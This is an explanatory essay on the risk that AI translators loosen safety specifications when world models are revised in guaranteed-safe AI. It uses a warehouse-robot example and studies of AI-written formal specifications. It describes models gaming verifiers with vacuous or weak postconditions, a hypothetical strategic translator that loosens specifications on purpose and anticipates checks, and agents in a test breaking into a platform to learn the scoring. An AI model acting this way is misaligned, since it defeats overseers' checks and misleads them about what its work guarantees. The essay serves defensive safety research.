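# Whether AI systems can be trusted to translate safety specifications into a revised world model

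## World models, safety specifications and what a translation must preserve

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by proof. Engineers write a *world model*, a mathematical description of the part of the world in which an AI system will act. They also write a *safety specification*, which uses the world model's terms to define which outcomes are acceptable. A program called the *verifier* then checks a proof that the system will produce only acceptable outcomes, or at least a proof of a bound on how often it will fail to.

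A world model has to change when, for example, a site gets new sensors or somebody finds that one variable was really two. The safety specification is written in the old model's variables, so somebody must then rewrite it in the new ones. This *translator* will probably be an AI system, quite possibly the same one that revised the model.

The verifier checks a system against whatever specification it receives. A translated specification is *looser* if it permits something that the original, faithfully carried over, would forbid. Even a valid proof against a looser specification can certify behaviour that nobody agreed to. Few researchers have studied this rewriting directly. Most of the evidence comes from related work on AI-written specifications for software and on AI translations of mathematics and law into formal languages. That evidence is useful only once it is clear what a correct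 translation would be.

### The framework and its levels

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. In the paper, a world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. When the modellers do not know the odds, a set represents their uncertainty better than a single distribution would, and the guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

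The safety specification is also a function. It takes a policy (the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. One can think of this number as the probability that nothing forbidden happens, though the definition is broader. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system passes if the result is in a permissible range.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the verifier must produce a quantitative result, such as a proof or a probability bound. They also say that the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring towards caution where feasible. This last requirement forces revisions. If a warehouse starts to admit visitors, its model leaves out some of the people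 inside, and the old guarantee no longer means what it did. The paper recommends monitoring a deployed system for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup ready to take over.

The verifier's guarantees hold only relative to the world model, but the framework can account for errors in that model. Suppose the model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps. Then a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. Uncertainty about the specification is harder to account for. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a distribution over several specifications, which could include rival translations, but someone has to assign each one a weight.

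They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The two columns below are separate scales, so entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, with tests against human-made models | Natural language, with a black-box AI system as interpreter |
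| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-generated, after a full audit by domain experts | Hand-written, for limited properties that are easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly abstract physical law | Logic at the top, with neural components standing for some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts that AI synthesises and humans audit |
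| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and strong guarantees begin at 8.

AI systems already have roles on both the world-model and specification ladders. For environments too complex to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that large language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so defines a distribution over outcomes. This model would be at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. At Level 5 on the specification ladder, AI systems synthesise the specification and humans audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to suggest and criticise specifications, and to generate cases in which two candidate specifications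 differ.

That last idea doesn't quite work, as it stands, for catching a loose translation. It would treat the old and new specifications as the two candidates and ask for a case on which they disagree. But two specifications can disagree about a case only if both assign it a verdict, and the old one assigns none to states described in a vocabulary it lacks. The formal definition has the same limit. It begins by fixing a set of world states, and every world model, and therefore every specification, is a function on that set. If the set changes, the old specification is mathematically undefined.

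The human audit also has to start again. Level 5 ranks where it does because people have examined each part, and nobody has yet examined the translated parts.

One system already does both jobs on a small scale. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an AI system for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The system writes a model of the game as a program. After observing a reward or revising its idea of the goal, a goal-grounding agent turns a plain-language account of the goal into Boolean requirements (conditions that are true or false) over the objects that the system has extracted. These requirements are conditions for winning a game and include no safety limits, so the example is evidence only that one system can do both jobs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a more ambitious vision, in which agents refine a predictive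 model while building the symbolic abstraction that verification works on. The vocabulary of such an agent's specification would come from the agent's own learning.

### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is paying for tools to put much of this into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with £59 million and planned from the start for specifications that change. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, asked for languages in which teams of humans, "and, later, AI systems", could define world models and specifications. It also asked for version control, so that a change to one component would pass through to the whole system and require only incremental changes to the proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a later call for software and interfaces, listed AI assistants that help write models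 and specifications, and the updating of both in response to counterexamples.

The programme has changed a good deal since. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that ARIA had meant to fund specialised machine learning, but he now expected many of those capabilities to arrive without its help. He wanted a wider toolkit instead, one that AI systems could themselves extend. Nora Ammann has since succeeded him. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, now describes two areas of work, tooling and applications. The applications are eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million.

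In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann moves £18 million from machine learning to tooling and expects the programme to close at the end of 2027. She has also become less hopeful about timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", which was part of the original plan. Her remark that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search and verification scale up matters more for translation than the budget does. The trust base is whatever has to be right for the guarantee to mean anything. When proofs were scarce and hard to produce, much of the worry was about the proofs. Once machines produce and check them in bulk, the remaining worries are the statement that the machines proved and the model they proved it in.

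ARIA is more optimistic in its cybersecurity call of the same month, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). It argues that people can use AI to work faster without having to trust it, because a small proof-checking program can check a proof no matter how anyone found it. This is right for proofs, which the program checks against a specification. But when AI translates the specification itself, the program has nothing to check the translation against. ARIA grants in the call that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in deployment, and it is funding a red team to attack the verified systems for that reason. Ammann lists how much people can gain from using AI in this work as an open question, since the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

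### Carrying a specification across

The simplest kind of specification sorts states into permitted and forbidden. Let S be the set of states in the old world model, and let P be the subset that the original specification permits. Let S′ be the set of states in the revised model, and let Q be the subset that the translator proposes to permit. A *correspondence map* c assigns to each revised state the old state that it refines, and is undefined on revised states with no old counterpart.

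The faithful translation is the set of revised states whose old counterpart lies in P:

c⁻¹(P) = { s′ ∈ S′ : c(s′) is defined and c(s′) ∈ P }

Suppose the verifier computes the specification's value as the lowest probability, across all the distributions that the world model allows, that the policy never leaves the permitted set Q. Adding a state to Q may raise this probability but cannot lower it. A looser specification is therefore never harder to satisfy than the faithful one, so a failed proof will not reveal that the specification is too loose.

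How much the definition settles depends on how the revision changed the variables. The easy case is a split, where the new model replaces "occupied" with two or more kinds of occupied. Every revised state still has exactly one old counterpart, so c is defined everywhere and the old verdict carries over to each new kind, leaving nothing to judgement. A translator might object, perhaps rightly, that one of the new kinds deserves a different verdict. But that would change the specification, so the translator should present it to people as a proposed change.

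Merging states is worse, because the old specification may not determine whether the merged state should be allowed. Suppose the old specification permitted a robot to move slowly near people but forbade it to move fast, and a revision replaces "slow" and "fast" with "moving". Such a revision can be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a more abstract set of states can make verification more tractable, with some loss of accuracy. But the revised state "near people and moving" covers one old state inside P and one outside it, and any function c that picks one discards the other. Including the merged state in Q allows the robot to move fast near people, while excluding it requires the robot to stand still whenever anyone is near, which the original never required.

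The remaining case is new states, which the formula for c⁻¹(P) leaves out. On a strict reading they are all forbidden, which is safe but can be absurd, since a robot may find itself in a new situation where every available speed is a violation. Permitting all of them is equally consistent with the original specification. With k new states, 2ᵏ specifications agree with the original wherever it applies, and logic alone is not enough to choose between them.

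A partial repair is to let c return the set of all old states that a revised state might correspond to, and to permit the revised state only if every member of the set lies in P. Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar relation to define a *sound abstraction*. The relation links each detailed state to a set of abstract ones, and the definition also requires every step that the detailed model can take to correspond, under the relation, to a step that the abstract model allows. This condition matters for specifications about behaviour over time, such as "after an alarm, stop before moving again", because a sequence of revised states translates into a possible sequence of old ones only if the old model allows those steps. In its 2024 call, ARIA asked for languages that could state and verify such relations between models, along with exact simulation and approximation within a known distance.

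This leaves open where the map c comes from. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) posed that question for an agent that has to translate its utility function into a new world model. But if c is given, a machine can try to prove that Q permits nothing whose counterpart in the old model falls outside P.

### The warehouse robot

For example, suppose a robot carries goods through a warehouse zone and must move slowly when the zone is occupied. The old world model has two variables, the zone (empty or occupied) and the robot's speed (slow or fast). That gives four states, and the specification forbids one of them, "occupied and fast".

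Then the warehouse installs tag readers and starts admitting visitors, and an AI system revises the model. In the revised model, the zone is empty, contains a tagged worker, contains an untagged person, or is hidden from the sensors. Combined with the two speeds, these four conditions make eight states.

The map c sends two of the four zone values, tagged worker and untagged person, to "occupied", so the fast state is forbidden for both. "Empty" stays "empty". c⁻¹(P) therefore contains four states: the two empty ones and the two slow ones with somebody there. The hidden zone has no counterpart in the old model, which was built on the assumption that the robot's sensors could see. The old specification doesn't settle whether either of the two hidden states is permitted, so four different new specifications are consistent with it.

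A hidden zone is either empty or occupied, and nobody knows which. Going slowly is permitted in both cases, but going fast is permitted in only one. The cautious way to close the gap is therefore to permit "hidden and slow" and forbid "hidden and fast", so that the translation permits five of the eight states.

Careful attention to the original wording would not necessarily have led to the same result, because the result depends on which wording the engineers happened to choose. "Be slow if the zone is occupied" and "be fast only if the zone is empty" are equivalent in the old model, since both forbid only the state "occupied and fast". They are no longer equivalent in the revised model if "occupied" is read as "tagged or untagged person present". The first then permits six states, including "hidden and fast", while the second forbids that state and permits the other five. Whoever wrote the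 original had no reason to prefer one sentence to the other, so the choice between them cannot be evidence of what anyone intended about hidden zones.

### Where looseness can hide

The translation may permit more than the cautious one does. The difference can come from the formula, the map or the world model. Slow states are permitted in every case, so the table lists only the fast ones.

| Revised state | Cautious translation | Loose formula | Loose map | Loose model |
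|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, fast | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Tagged worker, fast | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Untagged person, fast | Forbidden | **Permitted** | Forbidden | Forbidden, **with probability zero** |
| Hidden, fast | Forbidden | Forbidden | **Permitted, as "empty"** | Forbidden |
| States permitted, of eight | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The most obvious place for looseness to enter is the formula. If the translator writes "slow if a tagged worker is present or the zone is hidden", the permitted set wrongly includes "untagged and fast". This could be an honest mistake. Everyone in the old warehouse wore a tag, so "occupied" and "tagged worker present" described the same situations, and a translator that learned the word "occupied" from old records could easily confuse the two. Given the correct map, this kind of looseness is also the easiest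 to expose, because "untagged and fast" corresponds to "occupied and fast" in the old model, which P excludes.

That comparison stops helping when the map is loose. If the translator maps "hidden" to "empty", the set c⁻¹(P) includes "hidden and fast" even when computed correctly, and an automated check will confirm that everything Q permits corresponds to something the original permitted. The mapping can be hard to dispute, because the old sensors may well have reported "empty" whenever they detected nobody, even if their view was blocked. Hidden zones would then have appeared as empty in the old data. Whether the map is right depends on whether "empty" in the original specification meant a sensor reading or the absence of people. For a rule that exists to protect people, it surely meant the absence of people. But the old model used one word for both, so a translator can choose the meaning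 that restricts the robot less and cite the logs as support.

In the last case the formula and the map are both correct. Q is the cautious set of five, and "untagged and fast" is explicitly forbidden. However, the world model gives the presence of an untagged person probability zero, perhaps because the training logs contain no visitors. If a robot slows down only for tags and hidden zones, and an untagged person is present on one entry in a hundred, independently of other entries, the robot has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in a hundred entries. The verifier, working inside the model, correctly computes a chance of zero. The specification still contains the rule about untagged people, but the robot satisfies it in the model only because no untagged person ever appears there.

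The framework guards against this by requiring the world model to err towards caution. If the model returns a set of distributions, some of which give untagged people a probability of two per cent, the verifier has to consider those as well, and the same robot fails. But somebody has to decide that two per cent belongs in the set, and if one AI system both revises the model and translates the specification, the translator is the first to propose that number.

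## How AI translators err and why a looser specification pays

A translator can write a loose specification by mistake, even if it gains nothing from doing so. Researchers have measured how often AI systems make similar mistakes when they translate theorems between proof systems or write specifications for short programs. Those error rates don't transfer directly to world models, which describe very different things, but several of the same kinds of mistake would loosen a safety specification.

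### Mistakes that nobody rewarded

The most similar task is translation between proof assistants, programs that check every step of mathematics written in a formal language. Two proof assistants, like two world models, describe much the same things in different vocabularies, and both sides of the translation are formal. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five language models on translating theorems among four proof assistants (Lean 4, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light). With one attempt at each file, the best success rates were 29.1 per cent for statements and 10.5 per cent for full proofs, where success meant that the target system accepted the translation. Libraries caused much of the difficulty, as the success rate for proofs reached 29.7 per cent on files that define all their own terms but only 5.2 per cent on files that draw on a real mathematical library. A world model that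 engineers have extended for years would probably look more like the library files.

Stronger models have come out since, and a rejected translation does little harm because the failure is visible. Accepted translations are more of a concern, because a proof assistant that accepts a statement without a proof has checked only that it is well formed. Wu and colleagues therefore had a program try to derive each of 322 accepted Lean translations of competition problems from a reference version, and the reference version from the translation. Both derivations succeeded for 174, or 54 per cent. Some of the other 148 had changed the problem's meaning. Others may have been fine, since the program used a restricted set of methods and could miss a proof that exists. The real rate of drift is therefore presumably below 46 per cent. It includes translations that are stronger than the reference as well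 as weaker ones, and only the weaker ones resemble a looser safety specification.

AI-written specifications for software have similar problems. The vericoding benchmark is a large collection of formal specifications for which an AI system must write verified programs. Bursuc and colleagues audited specifications from it by hand in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) and found about a tenth of them too weak and a further sixth poorly translated.

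*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists typical mistakes that language models make when they turn an English assertion into a formula. They misuse the specification language, read in more than the sentence says, fit the formula to common cases, or forget part of the sentence. Reading in too much can make a specification tighter, while forgetting a requirement makes it looser, because every requirement rules something out. Fitting to common cases is dangerous when the rare case matters, as when a visitor without a tag walks into a warehouse where everybody used to wear one. So even a translator with no stake in the result may err more in one direction than the other.

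Some error rates are much lower. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write specifications for CLEVER, a set of programming problems in Lean. They found 98.8 per cent of the specifications arguably valid, while the benchmark's own scoring accepted 81.3 per cent. Both results are good, but they differ on more than one problem in six, and these are small textbook problems with a reference answer. A revised world model would have no reference answer, and somebody would have to decide what counts as arguably valid.

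### Verified against what?

A high acceptance rate from a verifier can mean very little. The clearest example comes from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can attach a *precondition* to a piece of code, stating what the code may assume about its inputs, and a *postcondition*, stating what it guarantees about its output. The verifier then tries to prove that the output satisfies the postcondition whenever the inputs satisfy the precondition. Without a postcondition, the verifier has no such guarantee to prove.

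Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny programs, and ran it ten times on each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the resulting programs. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to any predicate or function defined in the specification, and 94.7 per cent had no postcondition at all. Dafny had still proved something about these programs, for instance that they terminate, but not that they solve the problem. On two other benchmarks, Dafny accepted 97.2 and 92.2 per cent of the programs, and again fewer than 3 per cent of those accepted had a postcondition tied to the specification.

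The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the earlier system, contains an example with no postcondition, and the model followed that example. They warn that a missing reference does not by itself show that a specification is vacuous. A meaningful postcondition can spell out its condition without naming a predicate, and a named predicate can be one that is always true. Still, the 1.9 per cent shows that the headline figure of 99.1 per cent did not measure what most readers would assume.

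VCG, the system built by Vempaty and colleagues, rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Of the programs it accepted, 11.48 per cent on one benchmark and 14.82 per cent on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, though a failed test doesn't identify the cause. They illustrate how such a failure can happen with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a predicate called "MaxCorrect", but the predicate accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification. Exposing the error takes a check such as running the predicate on known wrong answers.

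Verification by AI can be more substantial than this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and its Linux environment.

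The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to crash it. The Russian technology site OpenNET explains in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that an automatic conversion turned these tests into formal specifications, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, which no human will read or needs to read. Because the properties came from the existing tests and not from Claude, it could not have made its work easier by weakening them.

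"Does not crash" means much the same thing for every library, so a mechanical conversion can translate it. "Moves slowly when the zone is occupied" is harder to translate this way.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the software engineer Alperen Keles points out that proofs need no outside review, while definitions and models do. Verification used to take so much expert labour that people could assume nobody would spend years on a trivial property, and researchers had reputations to protect. Peer reviewers and later users caught some of the remaining errors. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and says that this overwhelms the old ways of validating it. He proposes naming the properties that have been verified instead of calling the software itself verified, and those properties are what is in doubt when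 a safety specification has been translated.

### Ambiguity and the limits of translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that faithful translation is impossible in general, not just error-prone. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, someone has already stated a theorem correctly in Lean, and an AI system has to turn a written proof into a Lean proof of it. The task is done when Lean accepts the result. In the second, the AI system has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing its meaning.

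A small experiment shows why success at the easier job doesn't imply success at the harder one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative for every value strictly between −1 and 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead returned a correct proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted the new proof, but this didn't confirm the original argument.

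Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much larger work, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five, so its bound is slightly weaker, and its proof takes a different route. The researchers accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They object only that it does not verify the written proof, and they make no claim about whether that proof is correct.

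Bastounis and colleagues offer a theoretical result about ambiguity in mathematical prose. It uses the Solvability Complexity Index, which roughly counts how many nested limits an algorithm has to take to reach the right answer. An ordinary computable problem needs none. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, needs one. A machine can run the program, answering "no" until it stops and "yes" afterward. Its answer is eventually right, but an observer can't always tell when it has become final. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no finite number of limits is enough to resolve the ambiguities of mathematical text. In that sense, faithful translation from natural language is harder than the halting problem or any computable problem.

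Less of this applies to a revised world model than one might fear, because the old specification is already formal. Its permitted set P has an exact meaning, and so do the states of the revised model. Given the correspondence map c, a program can compute the faithful translation of a finite specification by going through the states one by one, and the warehouse model has only eight. When there are infinitely many states, there may be no general procedure for deciding whether the proposed set Q stays within the faithful translation, but the translator can still offer a machine-checkable proof that it does. A result about all possible texts is also weak evidence of how hard a particular text is.

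The ambiguity returns only in the map. In the old warehouse model, "empty" could have meant that the sensors detected nobody or that nobody was there. The old formulas can't show which meaning people intended, but that is a much smaller question than what a whole mathematical paper means.

The polynomial experiment matters more for safety specifications than the impossibility result does. The model changed the argument but still proved the same theorem, because the theorem's statement was fixed in advance and Lean checked the proof against it. An AI translating a specification rewrites the statement itself, so if the only test is whether a proof succeeds afterwards, the AI can pass by proving something other than what the original specification meant.

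### Why looseness is never a handicap

Write V_Q(π) for the verifier's score for a policy π, the lowest probability that it stays inside the permitted set Q, and let τ be the score that a policy needs to pass. The policies that the verifier can certify are then

Cert(Q) = { π : V_Q(π) ≥ τ }

Now suppose that a second permitted set R contains everything in Q and perhaps more. Since a larger permitted set never lowers a policy's score,

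Q ⊆ R  ⟹  V_Q(π) ≤ V_R(π) for every π  ⟹  Cert(Q) ⊆ Cert(R)

Enlarging the permitted set from Q to R never shrinks the set of certifiable plans. Any proof that a plan stays inside Q becomes a proof that it stays inside R by adding one line, which states that Q is contained in R. The planner can still choose any plan that was certifiable before, so for any task, the best certified plan is at least as good as it was.

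For example, suppose the warehouse robot takes 20 seconds to cross the zone fast and 40 seconds to cross it slowly. On half of its entries the zone is empty, on 30 per cent it is hidden from the sensors, and on 20 per cent the sensors show somebody there. Under the cautious translation the robot may go fast only when the zone is empty, so the average crossing takes 30 seconds. If the translator also lets the robot go fast when the zone is hidden, the average drops to 24 seconds. A manager who compares the two robots sees that both have a valid proof and that one crosses the zone in a fifth less time on average.

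If the best plan was already certifiable, loosening the specification to permit more plans brings no gain. The gain appears only where the specification was holding the system back, which is unfortunately where people had most reason to want the restriction.

Inside a large piece of ordinary software, a specification that is too weak causes problems for the code that depends on it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecRL* that when one piece of a program calls another, the verifier relies on the called piece's specification and ignores its code. Suppose a function returns the largest element of a list, but its specification guarantees only a number at least as large as every element. Then code that needs the result to be in the list can't be verified, even though the function works. Somebody will notice and have to tighten the specification. By contrast, an overall safety specification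 is the last thing anyone proves, so no later proof fails if it guarantees too little, and the people who rely on it find out some other way.

### Three kinds of translator

All of this would be harmless if nothing in the process responded to the gain from a looser specification. How strongly a translator responds depends on how it generates proposals and which of them are kept.

An *erring translator* makes random mistakes. It may be careless or not capable enough, but the looseness of its proposals is unrelated to what they would permit. A *selected translator* also has no plan, but its looser proposals survive more often because training rewards them or because engineers keep whichever version makes the proof succeed. A *strategic translator* loosens the specification on purpose and anticipates the checks. A single loose proposal doesn't show which kind of translator wrote it. For example,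 "Hidden means empty" could be an honest misreading of the old logs, a habit reinforced by training, or a deliberate choice of the reading that is easiest to defend.

Revisions can loosen a specification more often than they tighten it even when the AI system has no bias in either direction, because people are more likely to notice tight errors. Suppose a translator errs in one revision out of ten, half the time too tightly and half the time too loosely. When a translation is too tight, a proof fails or the robot stands still, so somebody complains and the translator tries again. When it is too loose, nothing visible happens. If people catch every tight error and no loose one, each revision ends up loose with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. After ten revisions, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one has loosened the specification.

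Repeated attempts at a single revision have a similar effect. Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of loose proposals, which sounds respectable, and passes the other 5 per cent. If a translator submits 20 loose proposals and the check's verdicts on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A check that passed only 1 per cent of loose proposals would still have an 18 per cent chance of letting at least one through in 20 attempts. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the check would have to pass no more than about one loose proposal in 400.

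The independence assumption can fail in either direction. Twenty proposals from one model may all contain the same mistake, in which case they pass or fail together and the chance that at least one passes stays near 5 per cent. But if the translator sees why each proposal failed, its later attempts will be better aimed, and the chance could exceed 64 per cent. A strategic translator may not need to see any failures if it can work out beforehand which loose proposals the check would miss. Its overseers then learn very little from the 5 per cent figure, because it was measured on different proposals from those the translator would choose to submit.

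### What optimisation does to weak specifications

Training is selection on a large scale. In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to write Dafny programs. Each task included an English description, a formal specification and an empty program body to fill in. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks all came from the vericoding benchmark. The model wrote eight programs for each training task, and the training procedure reinforced the ones that scored better than the rest of their group.

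A program received a reward of 1 if it compiled and Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Tan had foreseen that a model could cheat by editing the specification. It could replace "the output is sorted" with "true", or add a precondition that only an empty list satisfies. So the scoring program compared the preconditions and postconditions in the model's answer with the originals, and gave zero to any answer that had changed them. It also gave zero to answers containing commands that tell Dafny to assume a contradiction or to skip verification.

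The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so the model appeared to have learned to write verified software. The reward is not quite a pass rate because it includes partial credit for programs that merely compile, but an average of 0.581 is possible only if at least 53 per cent of the programs verified.

Tan then read the model's programs for the five validation tasks whose outputs the training run had logged. Many of the verified programs were very short. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the formal postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the right answer, and the model's program called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications. Tan presents these examples only as a diagnosis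 of the mechanism, and five tasks can't show how much of the overall gain came from such tricks.

Next, he had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification captured the English description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed this filter. On these, the same kind of training raised the reward on held-out tasks from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, but it fell back to 0.097 by the end of the run. The filtered tasks were harder as well as better specified, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure cheating alone. When the model could also see the verifier's error messages and try again, the share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

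Tan's first run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. With that many calls, the model is likely to hit even a very small hole. If each call independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it, the chance of at least one hit would be about 86 per cent. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did on that call.

Tan's model exploited weak specifications that were already there. It did not write them, and because edits were banned, it would have gained nothing by doing so. The thesis is therefore not evidence that AI systems loosen specifications when they have a reason to. It does establish that optimisation exploits looseness wherever a translation has left it, so a system that plans against the translated specification could do damage even if the translator made only an innocent mistake.

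The evidence on writing is thinner. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes an early system that translated verified programs from Dafny into Verus, a verification system for Rust, and used its successful translations as examples for later rounds. A translation with a weakened specification could verify easily and then serve as an example for more weakened translations. The designers therefore added a stage that criticised each translation and rejected those whose specifications no longer matched the original. The system was a selected translator in almost the exact sense used here, working between two formal languages, and its designers evidently thought that the verifier alone would select for weakened specifications.

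Vempaty and colleagues describe a more recent example from the development of VCG, in which AI agents write both the specifications and the programs and keep repairing them until Dafny accepts the result. Before launch, an internal audit found that about 27 per cent of the accepted components had no postcondition tied to the specification. In one of them, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the program returned 0. Tan's cowbell task had the same condition, but here an AI system had written it, next to a much stronger predicate that it left unused. The 27 per cent figure is rough, and confirming it would require the original records. Nobody compared the system with one that lacked the repair loop, so it is unclear whether the pressure to pass the verifier caused the weak postconditions or the agents would have written them anyway.

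*SpecRL* comes closest to an experiment on the question. It trains a model to write specifications for working programs that have none. A reward for verification alone would score the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies, as highly as a good specification. Huang and colleagues therefore run each program on some inputs, replace the outputs with wrong ones, and reward a verified specification according to the share of these incorrect input-output pairs it rejects.

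In their running example, the program returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The four test pairs match the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong answers 14, 100 and 3, and the empty list with the wrong answer 99. A specification that covers only non-empty lists, and requires only that the answer be at least as large as every element, rejects one of the four pairs and scores 0.25. One that also requires the answer to be in the list scores 0.75. The postcondition "true" rejects none, so it ranks lowest among the specifications that verify.

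Across four base models, training this way produced more accurate specifications than training with a reward modeled on an earlier system, ReForm, which relies on feedback from the verifier. This supports the idea that the reward affects how tight a specification is, although a model that fails to learn to write tight specifications has not necessarily learned to loosen them. The method also needs a working program to determine which outputs are impossible. If the program is wrong, the best-scoring specification accurately describes the wrong program. A translator between world models would need some other standard, and the obvious candidate is the old specification, as far as the correspondence map can translate it.

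None of these experiments involved a strategic translator, as the models had no apparent view of who would check their work or how. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

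## Round-trip checks that translate back and compare

A *round-trip check* tests a translated specification by translating it back and comparing the result with the original. The check takes little effort, and AI systems can run it on thousands of specifications. Its value depends on who or what translates the specification back, and on what the comparison leaves out.

### From the old model to the new one and back

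When both specifications are formal, a program can translate back without an AI system. The translator supplies its permitted set Q and the correspondence map c. For each old state, the program finds the revised states that c maps to it (its *refinements*), checks which of them are in Q, and uses the results to derive a verdict for the old state. A solver then searches for an old state whose derived verdict differs from the original specification's.

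The refinements of a single old state may have different verdicts, so the program needs a rule for combining them. It could read the old state as permitted only if Q permits all its refinements, or it could settle for some refinement:

All refinements: P_all = { s ∈ S : every s′ with c(s′) = s is in Q }

Some refinement: P_some = { s ∈ S : at least one s′ with c(s′) = s is in Q }

The loose warehouse formula, "slow if a tagged worker is present or the zone is hidden", forbids "tagged and fast" but wrongly permits "untagged and fast". These are the two refinements of the old state "occupied and fast". Under the "all refinements" rule, the old state translates back as forbidden. The original also forbids it, so the loose translation passes. Under the "some refinement" rule, it translates back as permitted, and the solver reports a mismatch.

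The "all refinements" rule is poorly suited to catching looseness, even though it sounds more cautious. It has a stricter test for what counts as permitted, so it makes the new specification look stricter than it is. The rule is good at catching translations that are too tight, such as one that forbids "untagged and slow". An engineer who wants to catch both faults has to run both rules. For loosening alone, the "some refinement" rule is enough on the states that the map covers, and it amounts to a no-loosening obligation that a machine can prove.

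| Proposed translation | "All refinements" rule | "Some refinement" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious translation | Passes | Passes |
| Loose formula: permits "untagged and fast" | Passes | **Caught** |
| Tight formula: forbids "untagged and slow" | **Caught** | Passes |
| Loose map: calls "hidden" "empty" and permits "hidden and fast" | Passes | Passes |

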